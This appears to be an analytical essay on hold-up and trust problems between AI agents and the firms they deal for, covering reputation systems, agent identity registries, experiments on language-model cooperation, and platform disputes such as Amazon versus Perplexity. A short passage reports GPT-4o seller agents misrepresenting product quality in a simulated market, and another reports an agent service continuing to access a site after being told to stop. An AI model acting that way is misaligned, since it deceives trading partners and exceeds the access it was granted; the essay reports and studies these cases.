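When the agreed price leaves the seller more profit, the buyer saves more by refusing to pay it and loses less from a damaged reputation, so news of the refusal must be more reliable to deter the buyer.

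Sellers also have to hear about a default quickly. If the buyer can default on four sellers in a row at a price of 8 before the news spreads, it saves about 27.5 and later loses about 26.2, so defaulting is profitable. Software agents make this more likely because they can handle many deals at once. A buyer that deals with all ten sellers on the same day, once every ten rounds, can cheat them all before any of them hears, and its discount factor is back to 0.35.

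### How a group can enforce promises

Economists call this kind of protection community enforcement. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) extends the theory of repeated dealing to people who keep changing partners. It gives an example in which a community cooperates even though each member knows only its own experience. It also shows that a community can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a label, such as a reputation, membership or licence, and the community updates the labels systematically.

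Without labels, cooperation can rest on contagion, in which a member who has been cheated starts cheating others, who do the same, until the damage reaches the original cheat. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, associate contagion with large groups that know little about past behaviour, whereas small groups can watch their members and exclude offenders. Collective punishment can end cooperation for good after a single mistake, as Friedman and Resnick (2001) found in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* for a rule under which everybody stops cooperating after any defection. A label that lets sellers punish only the defaulter avoids this problem.

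The standard historical example is the Maghribi traders, eleventh-century merchants who relied on agents overseas. *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (Greif 1993) argued that they belonged to a coalition that shared information about agents, so an agent who cheated one merchant risked losing work from the rest. *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* (Edwards and Ogilvie) replied that none of the evidence shows that such a coalition existed, and that the traders used formal courts to enforce their agreements. Greif rejected the criticism in *Contract enforcement and institutions among the Maghribi Traders*. Edwards and Ogilvie do accept that some of the traders formed a web of trusted associates that helped with enforcement, so the dispute is mainly about whether reputation could enforce agreements without courts.

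### Honest disputes and false reports

Outsiders often can't tell a default from an honest dispute. A buyer that withholds payment can say that the connector didn't work, and the other sellers have to guess who is right.

Suppose that in each round there is a probability *e* that sellers wrongly blacklist a buyer that paid. A good reputation is then worth less, because the buyer may lose it anyway. At a price of 8 its value is

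*V* = 4/(1 − 0.9(1 − *e*)).

Defaulting raises the chance of losing it from *e* to *p*, so the buyer pays if 0.9(*p* − *e*)*V* ≥ 8, which simplifies to

*p* ≥ 0.22 + 3*e*.

If sellers wrongly blame an honest buyer 10% of the time, they must catch at least 52% of real defaults for reputation to sustain the promise. Each additional percentage point of false blame raises that minimum by three points, so reputation cannot sustain the promise once sellers wrongly blame honest buyers more than about 26% of the time.

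Shorter punishments reduce the harm from mistakes. If every default becomes known, sellers need to withhold adapted units for only three rounds, which costs the buyer 4 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73) = 9.8, more than the 8 it saved by defaulting. A wrongly blamed buyer then loses 9.8 instead of 36. Hadfield and Koh raise the same issue for AI agents that break a contract by accident, and cite theoretical work in which erasing old records sometimes supports cooperation better than keeping them.

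If a good reputation is worth 36 to the buyer, a seller can also demand more than the agreed price by threatening to report a default that never happened. The buyer is then the one with something to lose. Fear of retaliation can suppress true reports as well. Friedman and Resnick mention that eBay users hesitated to leave negative feedback in case the other side did the same.

Sellers can guard against this by giving more weight to reports that include a test result and a payment record. But relying on such evidence narrows reputation's advantage over a contract, because the quality of an approval rule or a tuned prompt is as hard to show to other sellers as to a court. Reputation still has an advantage because other sellers need less proof than a court does. For example, a seller can turn down a buyer merely because three unconnected suppliers have complained.

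### Cheap new identities

A buyer with a bad record may come back under another name. Suppose it withholds a payment of 8, and a new identity costs *F*. If sellers treat newcomers as well as established buyers, the buyer gains 8 − *F* by defaulting and starting again. It therefore defaults whenever *F* is less than 8, however widely the old name's record is known, and it can do so again in every round.

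Sellers can respond by treating newcomers worse, which Friedman and Resnick describe as making them "pay their dues". In the example, sellers could supply a new buyer with only plain units for three rounds. The buyer loses 9.8 as a result, so changing names is no longer profitable. Honest newcomers lose the same amount, because nobody can tell them from returning cheats.

Friedman and Resnick estimated how much this distrust lowers payoffs in a large population whose members meet at random. Each player earns 1 if both cooperate and nothing if both cheat, and newcomers replace a share α of the players in every round. The average payoff is close to 1 when identities are fixed and mistakes are rare. They proved that when players can change names for free, the average cannot be much higher than 1 − α/(2 − α). This limit falls as turnover rises, from about 0.95 when 10% of players are new in each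 round to about 0.89 when 20% are.

If possible, someone should receive the dues. A new buyer that pays 12 in advance for each of its first three adapted units gives up the same 4 a round, but the seller receives the money and still adapts the units. This works only if concern for its own reputation keeps the seller from taking the 12 and supplying a plain unit.

An explicit entry fee is simpler, but it keeps out honest buyers with little to gain. At a price of 8, a buyer that expects to make only two purchases gains less than 8 from adapted units, so a fee high enough to deter cheats would deter it too. Friedman and Resnick point out that a refundable bond requires some authority to decide when a player forfeits it. They prefer "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers, where an intermediary checks each person's identity and issues them one pseudonym per market. Blind signatures, a cryptographic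 technique, prevent the intermediary from learning which pseudonym belongs to whom.

### The model, the agent or the principal

For AI agents, an intermediary would first have to decide what counts as a single party. A bad record could attach to the underlying model, the deployed agent or the principal.

If sellers track defaults by model and blacklist the model after any default, they also punish firms that did not default. Suppose 100 firms use the same model, and each has a 1% chance of defaulting in any round. For any one firm, the chance that none of the other 99 defaults is only about 37%, so its weight on the next round falls from 0.9 to about 0.33. It might as well cheat before another firm's default gets the model blacklisted. A model's record is still useful for predicting mistakes, such as running out of money or misreading a contract.

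*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* notes that deployed agents are so easy to replace that they may lack the stable reputation reciprocity needs. An agent's identity may also be for sale. Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, counted 1,961 changes of ownership among the first 10,000 agents on one public registry. Many of these transfers may be innocent, since some platforms register identities in bulk, then hand them out to users. But a seller that sees a long, clean record should check whether the present owner earned it.

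The principal keeps any payment it withholds, so the record of past dealings should normally be attached to the principal. An established retailer can't easily abandon its name, customers and premises to escape a bad record, but the owner of a shell company can register a new one, usually for far less than $8,000. Sellers should therefore treat an agent as a newcomer if its principal has no history, however well known the agent's model is.

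### What existing systems record

Agents already have ways to identify themselves, though most of these record little about past conduct. In the Agent2Agent protocol, each agent can publish an Agent Card that describes what it does and how to reach it. Those who build on the protocol must decide how to handle trust.

ERC-8004, a proposed standard that went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026, tries to fill that gap with three public registries.

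| System | What it records | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Card | The agent's abilities and address | Past behaviour |
| ERC-8004 identity registry | Owner, payment wallet and a link to a description of services | Any check that the agent works |
| ERC-8004 reputation registry | The reviewer's address, a score and labels for what it measures | Required proof that the two sides did business |
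| ERC-8004 validation registry | An independent checker's verdict on a piece of work | No live version on the main networks by May 2026 |

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) puts the number of agent identities on blockchain registries at more than 550,000 by October 2026. Registration means little by itself. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* covers about 173,000 ERC-8004 registrations on three blockchains up to May. Only 3%, 4% and 15% of the agents on the three blockchains had a valid description listing at least one service.

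The scores are even less reliable. At least 98.7% of the reviews on each blockchain came with no evidence of a payment or task. Any account except those of the agent's owner and operator may submit a review, and the owner can evade this restriction by opening another account. One extra review could lift the typical agent's average above 90 out of 100, for between $0.0027 and $0.055. The registry also accepts scores far outside the 0–100 range. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and a single score of about −155,000 would have cut its average to zero.

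Many reviewers appear to have worked together. Between 59% and 91%, depending on the blockchain, got their first funds from a source that had also funded other reviewers. Shared funding doesn't prove coordination, but the largest groups also gave many agents the same scores and labels. Removing the suspect reviews would leave 16%, 78% and 87% of rated agents on the three blockchains with no reviews.

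These registries mostly hold clients' opinions of providers, but a builder wants to know whether clients pay. Public payment records help a little, since they show that a partner has paid other suppliers. They don't show the payments it withheld.

Better rules could make the scores harder to fake. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends tying each review to a settled payment, using medians instead of averages, and limiting the influence of each principal instead of each account.

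Zhang and colleagues propose limiting losses directly. In their design, each participant sets how much it will risk on each participant it trusts, and a payment goes through only if a chain of these trust links has enough unused capacity. If honest agents have two links of 10 each to a group of fraudsters, they can lose at most 20, however many fake identities the group creates. Losses stayed within the limit in tests with up to 10,000 fake identities. The design protects clients that pay before delivery, but a builder could apply the same idea by capping its unpaid work for a new partner at the amount that firms it trusts will vouch for.

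### How language models respond to reputation

Even an accurate record protects a builder only if other agents act on it. The evidence from experiments is mixed.

In the reputation games run by Tewolde and colleagues, agents met different partners from round to round and could see each partner's last three rounds. On the study's scale from 0 to 1, the six models averaged 0.32, compared with 0.07 in one-off games and 0.59 with a fixed partner. Agents that also saw how their partner's earlier partners had behaved averaged only 0.23, although this information in theory helps to distinguish a cheat from someone who punished a cheat.

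When a partner had just cheated, the models punished it by cheating 80% to 100% of the time. They did not reward cooperation, and cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history.

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) got much better results from gossip. In their main game, one agent could give up *c* to give another a larger benefit *b*, and no pair met twice. The recipient then posted a public message about what the first agent had done, in a tone ranging from praise to harsh criticism. In theory, agents can sustain cooperation if the discount factor is at least *c*/*b*. With *c* = 8 and *b* = 12, this threshold is 2/3, the same as in the adaptation example.

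| Model | Cooperation without gossip | Cooperation with gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

The agents also coped with some dishonesty. They gradually stopped helping an agent that always cheated. When two cheats praised each other and slandered everyone else, the honest agents still earned more than the cheats with most of the models. Replacing the messages with a 1 or 0 sharply reduced cooperation unless the agents had agreed on what the digits meant. Even then, several models did worse. A short account of what a buyer did may therefore protect sellers better than a score.

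Several differences between the two studies could explain the gap. Tewolde and colleagues mixed six models and showed agents only past moves, with a 20% chance that each round was the last. Zhu and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 and let agents judge one another. A market of agents from many companies looks more like the first study, so a builder can't count on the higher figures.

Reputation is weaker still when quality is hard to judge. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated markets for expert services, where customers can't tell how much work they needed. Reputation had no consistent effect on the experts' honesty, and its benefits were less stable than in experiments with people.

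In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o agents trade goods whose quality only the seller knew. Sellers misrepresented quality when ratings were the only check on them. They did so less when they could attach a warrant, a deposit that went to the buyer if the advertised quality proved false. Ratings are less effective when a seller is about to leave the market. Lei and colleagues cite research in which negative feedback about eBay sellers rose by 44% before they left the site. A builder whose partner is about to close or change owners should therefore ask for a deposit, however good the partner's record is.

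The builder can also make it more likely that others will hear of a default. Software contracts often include confidentiality clauses, and one that covers payment disputes could stop the builder from warning anyone. Before it starts work, the builder should reserve the right to report an unpaid invoice, along with the test result that shows the money was due.

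## Reducing dependence on one partner

Contracts, repeated dealings and reputation restrain a partner that could take advantage of a builder. A builder can also use open standards, keep other customers and suppliers, and secure access to the systems its work needs, so that the partner has less to take.

### What open standards make reusable

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a standard way for agents to use outside tools and data. An MCP server is a program that connects to a database or service and lists the functions agents can call and the inputs each one needs. Any agent that follows the protocol can read the list and call the functions, so a builder that writes a database connector as an MCP server can offer it to every customer whose agents use MCP.

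The Agent2Agent protocol lets one agent send another a task and receive the result without being told which tools or databases the other uses. A supplier's agent that answers questions about stock through the protocol can serve a second retailer without new messaging code.

Standards for ordinary websites are less advanced. WebMCP, which Google and Microsoft engineers proposed, lets a site publish its search and checkout functions for agents to call. According to TinyFish's *The Structured Surface*, Expedia, Shopify, Target and six other companies are testing it. But it is still a proposal, on trial in Chrome, and the makers of Firefox and Safari have not committed to it.

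Klein and Wieczorek blame the failure of earlier attempts at universal connection software on rigid data formats that broke whenever a connected system changed. They expect agents to do better because a language model can match fields with different names. Their forecast of cheaper integration also assumes that new versions of a protocol will keep working with old connectors.

### What stays specific to one partner

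Two systems can follow the same protocol and still interpret the data they exchange differently. A field called "delivery date" may hold the day an order left the warehouse in one firm's records and the day it arrived in another's.

| Part of an integration | What a standard can settle | What still depends on the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Data | How to request a record | What each field means |
| Permissions | How an agent proves who it is | Which records it may read or change |
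| Stored records | How to read and write them | Years of history kept in one system |
| Workflows | How to call each step | The approvals, exceptions and tuned instructions |

In the retailer's pipeline, standards would mainly help with the scheduling and the database connector, which the builder could already reuse. The $16,000 that the builder could lose comes entirely from the field conversions, approval rules and tuned instructions.

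The builder can reduce that loss by making its work easier to reuse. Suppose it spends an extra 2 (thousand dollars) to write the field conversions around a common data format, so that half of that work, worth 4.5, would carry over to another customer. If the retailer pushes the price down as far as it can, the builder loses 13.5 instead of 16. If the retailer pays in full, the builder earns 8 instead of 10. The extra work is worthwhile only if the chance of such a hold-up is above 44%, unless it also helps the builder win other customers.

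A standard interface also makes the builder easier to replace, because another firm's agent can call the same functions. This helps protect the retailer if the builder raises its price, but it also leaves the builder less able to resist a price cut.

### Keeping a second customer

A second potential buyer can protect the seller in the adaptation example even if it buys nothing. Suppose the seller can spend an extra *k* to make the adapted unit suit another buyer, who would pay 11 for it and nothing for a plain one. The first buyer then has to offer 11. The seller earns 3 − *k* by adapting the unit and 1 by selling a plain one, so it will spend up to 2 to make the adapted unit suit the second buyer.

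The first buyer also gains, earning 22 − 11 = 11 instead of 9. It would therefore contribute up to 2 in advance, even though the second buyer's offer will force it to pay more later. Together, the two sides could cover any *k* up to 4, the whole joint gain from the adaptation. The second buyer's offer must still be open when the first buyer names its price, so a written offer with a late expiry date is worth more than an expression of interest.

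If the seller can sell copies to both buyers, the 11 from the second buyer is enough to cover the cost of adapting. An exclusivity clause prevents that second sale, so a builder should charge extra for accepting one. In the pipeline example, exclusivity stops the builder from using parts worth 14 on another job while the deal lasts. If such a job is available, the builder should ask for at least 14 more than it would without the clause.

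Serving other customers also adds work, since each has its own formats, updates and support requests. And a better fallback can make an informal promise harder to sustain.

### Keeping a second supplier

The retailer also depends on its builder. Suppose that replacing the builder in the second year would cost the retailer 30 for a new pipeline and 10 in delayed orders. The builder could demand almost 40 more before the retailer would be better off leaving.

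The retailer could keep a second firm ready by giving it test access and a small share of the orders. If this costs 4 a year and cuts the cost of switching to 15, the retailer pays 12 over three years to reduce its exposure by 25. That is worthwhile only if the builder is more than 48% likely to exploit its position fully. Keeping the documentation and acceptance tests up to date is less effective but much cheaper. If it costs 1 a year and cuts the cost of switching to 25, it is worthwhile only if that likelihood is above 20%.

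A builder whose agent relies on one company's model can take a similar precaution by regularly running its acceptance tests on a rival model. Cursor had rival models ready when OpenAI threatened to leave.

This remedy fails when only one firm controls what the agent needs. A shopper's agent can compare many shops, but only Amazon can provide the shopper's Amazon account.

### When a platform shuts an agent out

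The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon repeatedly asked Perplexity to remove Amazon from the service. In a statement, Amazon argued that apps that buy from other businesses should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. According to RetailWire, Perplexity replied that Amazon was protecting its advertising, because agents "don't have eyeballs" to see ads and cannot be persuaded to buy more.

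On 9 March 2026, a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she found strong evidence that Perplexity had broken federal and state computer-crime laws by continuing to access the systems after Amazon told it to stop and by sending private user data to its own servers. The appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case.

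On 4 August, an appeals court cancelled the injunction against Perplexity's AI shopping agent. The decision depended on how Perplexity's browser, Comet, works, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. Comet runs on the user's computer and requests pages from Amazon like any other browser. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. Because those servers never contact Amazon's directly, the court held that the user was accessing Amazon, using the assistant as a tool. The court left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

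The ruling gives agent developers much less than a right of access. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges as writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They left other legal claims open and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. The case continues in the lower court, and the ruling does not require Amazon to make its site work with agents.

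Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that in September 2026 Amazon blocked Meta's personal agent, Muse, after asking Meta to remove Amazon's site from it. Muse runs on its own virtual computer in the cloud and opens its own browser there, according to PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp, US only*. The argument that the user is the one accessing Amazon may therefore be harder to make for Muse than for Comet.

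Other companies followed in October. *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents* (Neely, The Verge, 2026) summarises reports that JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab were blocking agents from customer accounts, Delta was stopping them from booking tickets, and Yelp would admit only agents that paid for its data licensing programme. Meta responded that a business that turns away a personal agent also turns away the customer it acts for.

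Most of these companies refused access without asking for better terms, so their refusals were not hold-up in the strict sense. Yelp's policy comes closer. Charging for data would become hold-up if a developer had adapted its agent to Yelp while access was free, and Yelp then set its fee to capture the return on that work. Refusing access can discourage investment as much as hold-up does, since a developer that expects to be shut out has little reason to build.

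### Why platforms refuse

Banks have the clearest reason to be careful, because a mistaken transfer can cost someone their savings. JPMorgan's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, said in October that some agents moved money by using shared login details and reading the screen, which he considered unsafe. He also warned that customers who share their login details may be liable for what the agent does. His remarks appear in InternetUA's *Обмеження та заборони* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of an Engadget article.

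Agents also burden websites with traffic that is hard to assess. In *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, Rijo (2026) reports that Cloudflare, which sells tools for managing such traffic, listed 14 problems that agents cause and argued that nearly all of them fall on websites. When thousands of people use the same agent, a site may be able to identify the agent but not the person behind it. If one user commits fraud, the site may have to choose between tolerating it and blocking everyone who uses that agent.

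A further problem with messaging is that an agent that reads one person's account also reads what other people wrote. Zhang and Xu illustrate this with the dispute between the Chinese messaging service WeChat and ByteDance's assistant Doubao. An assistant in a WeChat account could summarise conversations, organise contacts and draft replies. The account holder may welcome the help, but friends and group members never agreed to share their messages with the assistant and may not know whether a person or a program wrote the replies they receive.

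Companies with these concerns may also have commercial motives. Amazon objects to outside shopping agents but offers its own "Buy for Me" function, which buys from other brands' sites. Some blocks are accidental. Muse ran into anti-bot checks at Walmart, one of Meta's partners, but Walmart said it had not designed the checks to stop AI assistants.

### A model of who should control access

Zhang and Xu model this conflict with three parties: a user, the provider of an AI agent and a platform. The user invests in setting up and monitoring tasks, the provider in adapting its agent to the platform, and the platform in security and infrastructure. No contract can fully cover these investments. After investing, the parties divide the resulting value according to the Shapley value.

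The Shapley value gives each party the average of what it adds to a group across every order in which the parties could join. Suppose the user, agent provider and platform create a value of 12 together. The user and platform create 6 without the agent, because the user can shop by hand. The agent provider and platform create 3 without the user's setup work, and nobody creates anything alone. If the platform can veto agents, the user and agent provider create nothing without it.

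Three parties can join in six orders. The agent provider adds nothing in the two orders where it joins first, or when it joins second, after the user. It adds 3 when it joins second, after the platform. In the two orders where it joins last, it adds 6 by raising the value from 6 to 12. Its share is the average, (0 + 0 + 0 + 3 + 6 + 6)/6 = 2.5.

Now suppose the user has a right to use an agent even if the platform objects, and can create a value of 3 this way without its cooperation.

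| | Platform can veto agents | User has a right to use an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Value the user and agent provider create without the platform's cooperation | 0 | 3 |
| User's share | 4 | 4.5 |
| Agent provider's share | 2.5 | 3 |
| Platform's share | 5.5 | 4.5 |

The veto also reduces the reward for further work. If *V* is the value that all three create and the subscripts mark the pairs, the agent provider's share is

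(2*V* + *v*<sub>UA</sub> + *v*<sub>AP</sub> − 2*v*<sub>UP</sub>)/6.

Suppose an improvement to the agent would raise *V* by 3. If the user has a right to use the agent, the improvement would also raise *v*<sub>UA</sub> by 1.5. The provider would gain 1 under the veto and 1.25 under the right of access. If the improvement costs 1.2, the provider makes it only under the right of access, although it is worth 3 to the group in either case.

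An unconditional right of access has a different drawback, because it forces a platform to admit unsafe agents that it could exclude if it had a veto. Agents can leak private data, enable fraud or overload a site, and in the model the provider bears only a third of this harm. The provider therefore won't spend 1 on a safeguard that prevents an expected loss of 2, because it would save only 0.67.

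### Making access conditional

Zhang and Xu propose a compromise in which a platform could refuse agents that fail a certification standard, but could not refuse a certified agent merely because it is a program. To qualify, an agent would need the user's explicit and revocable permission, limits on how much data and traffic it uses, reliable logs and a provider that accepts liability. The standard could be light for comparing products and much stricter for transferring money.

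A simulation illustrates the proposal, using numbers chosen to show how the model works rather than to estimate any real dispute.

| Who controls access | Agent provider's investment | Total welfare | Loss compared with the best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | 1.01 | 8.78 | 19.5% |
| User | 1.08 | 8.99 | 17.5% |
| Depends on certification | 1.96 | 9.86 | 9.5% |
| Best possible outcome | 1.89 | 10.90 | |

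Recalculating welfare from the model's formulas and Zhang and Xu's reported investment levels gives slightly different totals (8.6, 8.8, 9.6 and 10.8) but the same ranking.

In this simulation, moving control of access rights from the platform to the user raises the provider's investment by only 7% by itself. Certification has a larger effect because the safety standard forces the provider to invest more. The model uses a single number for investment in safety and in usefulness, so a provider that meets the standard automatically builds a more capable agent. In reality, a provider could spend heavily on logs and permissions without making the agent more capable, so the simulation probably overstates the benefit of certification.

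The best standard in the simulation also requires more investment than the provider would choose to make to get certified. Zhang and Xu suggest that this standard might need to be paired with lower access fees or a subsidy. If the standard is too strict, providers do not seek certification and the platform keeps its veto in practice.

In Zhang and Xu's illustration based on online shopping, certification cuts the loss from 20.2% under platform control to 9.6%. In their illustration based on a closed messaging service, it cuts the loss from 17.4% to 11.4%. They also tested 14 changes to their assumptions. The platform's veto reduced the provider's investment in all 14 cases, and certification gave the best result in 13.

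The choice of certifier matters as much as the standard. A platform knows its own weaknesses best but could use safety rules to exclude competitors. A government agency has less reason to do that but may be slow to update its rules. Zhang and Xu see advantages in independent auditors under public oversight, especially when the platform offers a rival agent.

### Tools for identifying agents

Some of the technology for conditional access already exists. Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* describes Web Bot Auth, which lets an agent prove its identity cryptographically. It also describes anonymous tokens, which let a site that knows a customer vouch for that customer's agent to other sites. Cloudflare also offers a scrambled user identifier, which lets a site act against one account without blocking everyone who uses the same agent.

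*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes that each site publish a file listing what agents may do there. Sites could then concentrate on blocking agents that ignore the file. The file would resemble robots.txt, which lists pages that search engines should not crawl.

Such tools should reduce accidental blocks and give sites less reason to exclude every agent. They don't prevent hold-up, because the site still decides which agents to admit and can change its terms after a developer has adapted to them.

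### Access rules already in force

European law gives customers some protection against dependence, though little of it covers agents. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives users of connected devices rights to the data their devices generate and requires cloud providers to make switching easier. A builder can use these rights to move a customer's records to another service, which lowers the cost of adding a second supplier.

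Zhang and Xu point out that moving data out of an account is different from operating inside it. A platform can let customers export their records, as the law requires, and still ban agents from using their accounts. An agent can also help someone use an account without moving any data. Rights to data therefore do not determine whether an agent may place an order or send a message.

Competition law may apply to some of the remaining cases. AEI's *The Coming Fight to Define the Agentic Web* reports that the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into Meta over WhatsApp rule changes that restrict rival chatbots. Meta is thus defending these restrictions while objecting to other companies' limits on Muse.

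### Building without guaranteed access

A developer can still adapt its agent to a site that may later block it, provided the work pays for itself soon enough. Suppose the work costs 20 and earns 2 for every month of access, and the site blocks the agent with probability *q* at the end of each month. Access then lasts 1/*q* months on average, so the work earns 2/*q* on average, which is more than its cost if *q* is below 10%.

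A contract that guarantees three months' notice adds three months of income and raises the highest monthly chance of termination the developer can accept to about 14%. Reusable work helps more in this case. If half of the original investment of 20 would carry over to other sites, the developer has only 10 at risk and can accept a monthly chance of up to 20%, even without notice.

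## Choosing the remedy to fit the agents' dispositions

Deposits, neutral tests and spare suppliers all cost money. A builder can do without some of them if its partner's agent pays fairly or keeps its word, but the builder has to know how likely that is and how likely it must be to justify going without them.

### What the seller can expect from different buyers

In the adaptation example, a buyer that only maximises profit pays almost nothing once the seller has spent the 8. With that buyer, the seller needs an option the parties can't renegotiate, a result a neutral tester can verify, or enough future trade (a weight of at least 2/3 on the next round).

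A fair-minded buyer might refund the seller's cost and split the rest equally. An adapted unit is worth 22 and costs 8 to adapt, which leaves 14 to divide, so this buyer pays 8 + 7 = 15. For a plain unit it pays 5. Suppose a share *p* of buyers behave this way, the rest pay nothing, and the seller can't tell them apart. Without a contract, the seller adapts the unit if

15*p* − 8 ≥ 5*p*,

so *p* must be at least 0.8. Fair buyers have to be that common because they pay for plain units too. The seller gets only 10 more from them for work that costs 8.

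Other buyers may pay nothing voluntarily but keep their promises. Suppose a buyer makes a promise that no court will enforce, to pay 15 for an adapted unit and nothing for a plain one, and keeps it with probability *q*. The seller then adapts if 15*q* ≥ 8, so *q* must be at least about 0.53.

A seller may face some buyers that are fair and others that are not fair but keep promises. If *p* is the share of the first kind and *q* the share of the second, a seller that is promised 15 will adapt when 10*p* + 15*q* ≥ 8. If 40% of buyers are fair, the seller will adapt if another 27% keep promises, although neither group would be enough alone. A seller that doesn't know its buyer should therefore ask for an explicit promise even if it can't enforce one.

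However, a high promise is not a sign of good faith. A buyer that could get a plain unit for free earns 10 without promising anything, so if it cares about profit and intends to keep its word, it will promise at most 12. At that price, *q* must be at least 2/3. A buyer that intends to break its word can promise 20 because it doesn't plan to pay.

### When the seller refuses low offers

The seller's own disposition can also protect it. Suppose the buyer is sure that the seller will refuse any price below 15 for an adapted unit and below 5 for a plain one. The buyer pays those prices, because it gains 7 even at 15 and nothing without a sale. The seller then adapts the unit, because it earns 7 by adapting it and 5 by leaving it plain.

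The seller has to include the cost of its investment when it decides what is unfair. If it insists only on half of the unit's value, it still does better by not customizing the unit.

A seller can make a modest demand believable more easily than a large one. A buyer that offers 1 for an adapted unit gains 21 if the seller gives in. If the seller demands 15, the buyer gains 7 by agreeing, so it agrees only if it thinks the seller is at least 67% likely to refuse 1. If the seller demands 10, the buyer gains 12 by agreeing, so a 43% chance of refusal is enough. The seller still makes a profit of 2 at that price.

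After adapting a unit, the agents that Yao and colleagues tested accepted every offer of 1 or more. A seller using similar agents therefore can't rely on this protection without changing the agents' instructions.

### Matching protection to the agents

The table shows whether the seller adapts the unit, followed by its profit if it does and if it doesn't. The parties have already agreed to the promise and both options, each at a price of 15.

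| Agents | No contract | Plain promise | Renegotiable option | Option without renegotiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer maximises profit | No (−8, 0) | No (−8, 0) | No (−8, 0) | Yes (7, 0) |
| Buyer keeps promises but is otherwise selfish | No (−8, 0) | Yes (7, 0) | No (−8, 0) | Yes (7, 0) |
| Buyer splits the net gain equally | Yes (7, 5) | Yes (7, 5) | Yes (7, 5) | Yes (7, 0) |
| Buyer maximises profit but expects the seller to refuse less than an equal split | Yes (7, 5) | Yes (7, 5) | Yes (7, 5) | Yes (7, 0) |

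The promise-keeping buyer protects the seller under a plain promise but not under a renegotiable option, even though the option is a signed contract. The option doesn't oblige the buyer to buy, so a buyer that lets it lapse and offers 1 has broken no promise. This is an inference from the definition of an option, not an experimental result. If it is right, the seller can improve a renegotiable option by adding a promise from the buyer to buy at 15 if the seller has adapted the unit. A promise-keeping buyer would keep that promise even though a court couldn't enforce it.

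Ruling out renegotiation works with every buyer in the table, but the safeguards it requires may be expensive. The seller expects 15*q* − 8 with a plain promise, and earns 7 minus the cost of the safeguards with the option. So the option is worth having only if the safeguards cost less than 15(1 − *q*), which is 1.5 for a buyer that keeps nine promises in ten.

If the seller's agent is more trustworthy than the buyer's, the buyer can pay first. Suppose the buyer pays 9 in advance and the seller promises to adapt the unit. The buyer earns 13 if the seller keeps its promise and 1 if it doesn't, compared with 10 if it gets a plain unit for nothing. It should pay in advance if the seller is at least 75% likely to do the work.

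### Why instructions mattered in only one study

The difference between a promise and an option may also explain two results that seem to conflict. When Yao and colleagues removed the instruction to maximise profit, their agents behaved as before. In ContractSim, the catering simulation from *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, agents broke the contract unprovoked far less often when they were instructed not to.

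ContractSim's customers had agreed to make specific payments, so an agent that withheld one was breaking its word, and an instruction to keep its word applied directly. The buyers in the adaptation game had made no promises, so even a scrupulously honest agent was free to offer 1, with or without an option.

The two changes also differed in that deleting "maximise profit" leaves an agent that still works for the buyer and has no reason to give money away, whereas an instruction to keep the contract adds a new rule. Either explanation could account for the results, and neither study separates them. A firm could do so by letting buyers in the adaptation game promise 11 for an adapted unit, then comparing agents told to keep promises with agents that aren't. If the instruction raises payments under the promise but not under a renegotiable option, the promise accounts for the results.

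### Promises and threats between people

People keep promises in hold-up games more often than they carry out threats. In *Promises, Threats and Fairness*, Ellingsen and Johannesson (2004) gave students in Stockholm the chance to invest 60 Swedish kronor to create 100. A partner, acting as the buyer, then proposed how to divide the 100, and if the investor refused, both got nothing. Each pair played once and anonymously. In some pairs the buyer could send a written message before the investment, and in others the investor could send one with the investment decision.

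| | No messages | Buyer could write | Investor could write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| Share that invested | 35% | 53% | 64% |
| Average offer to the investor | 48.6 | 70.0 | 63.3 |
| Investor's average profit | −12.9 | 8.8 | −6.4 |

Buyers explicitly promised 70 or 80 before ten of the investments, and they kept all ten promises. Nine investors threatened to refuse anything below a stated amount. Five of their partners offered less, and only one of those five investors carried out the threat. Another of the five had threatened to refuse anything below 80 but accepted 30.

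The samples are small, and the rise in investment when buyers could write was not statistically significant. But only the investors who heard from their buyers made money on average. Buyers made 17 such promises, and seven attracted no investment, although they were worded much like the others.

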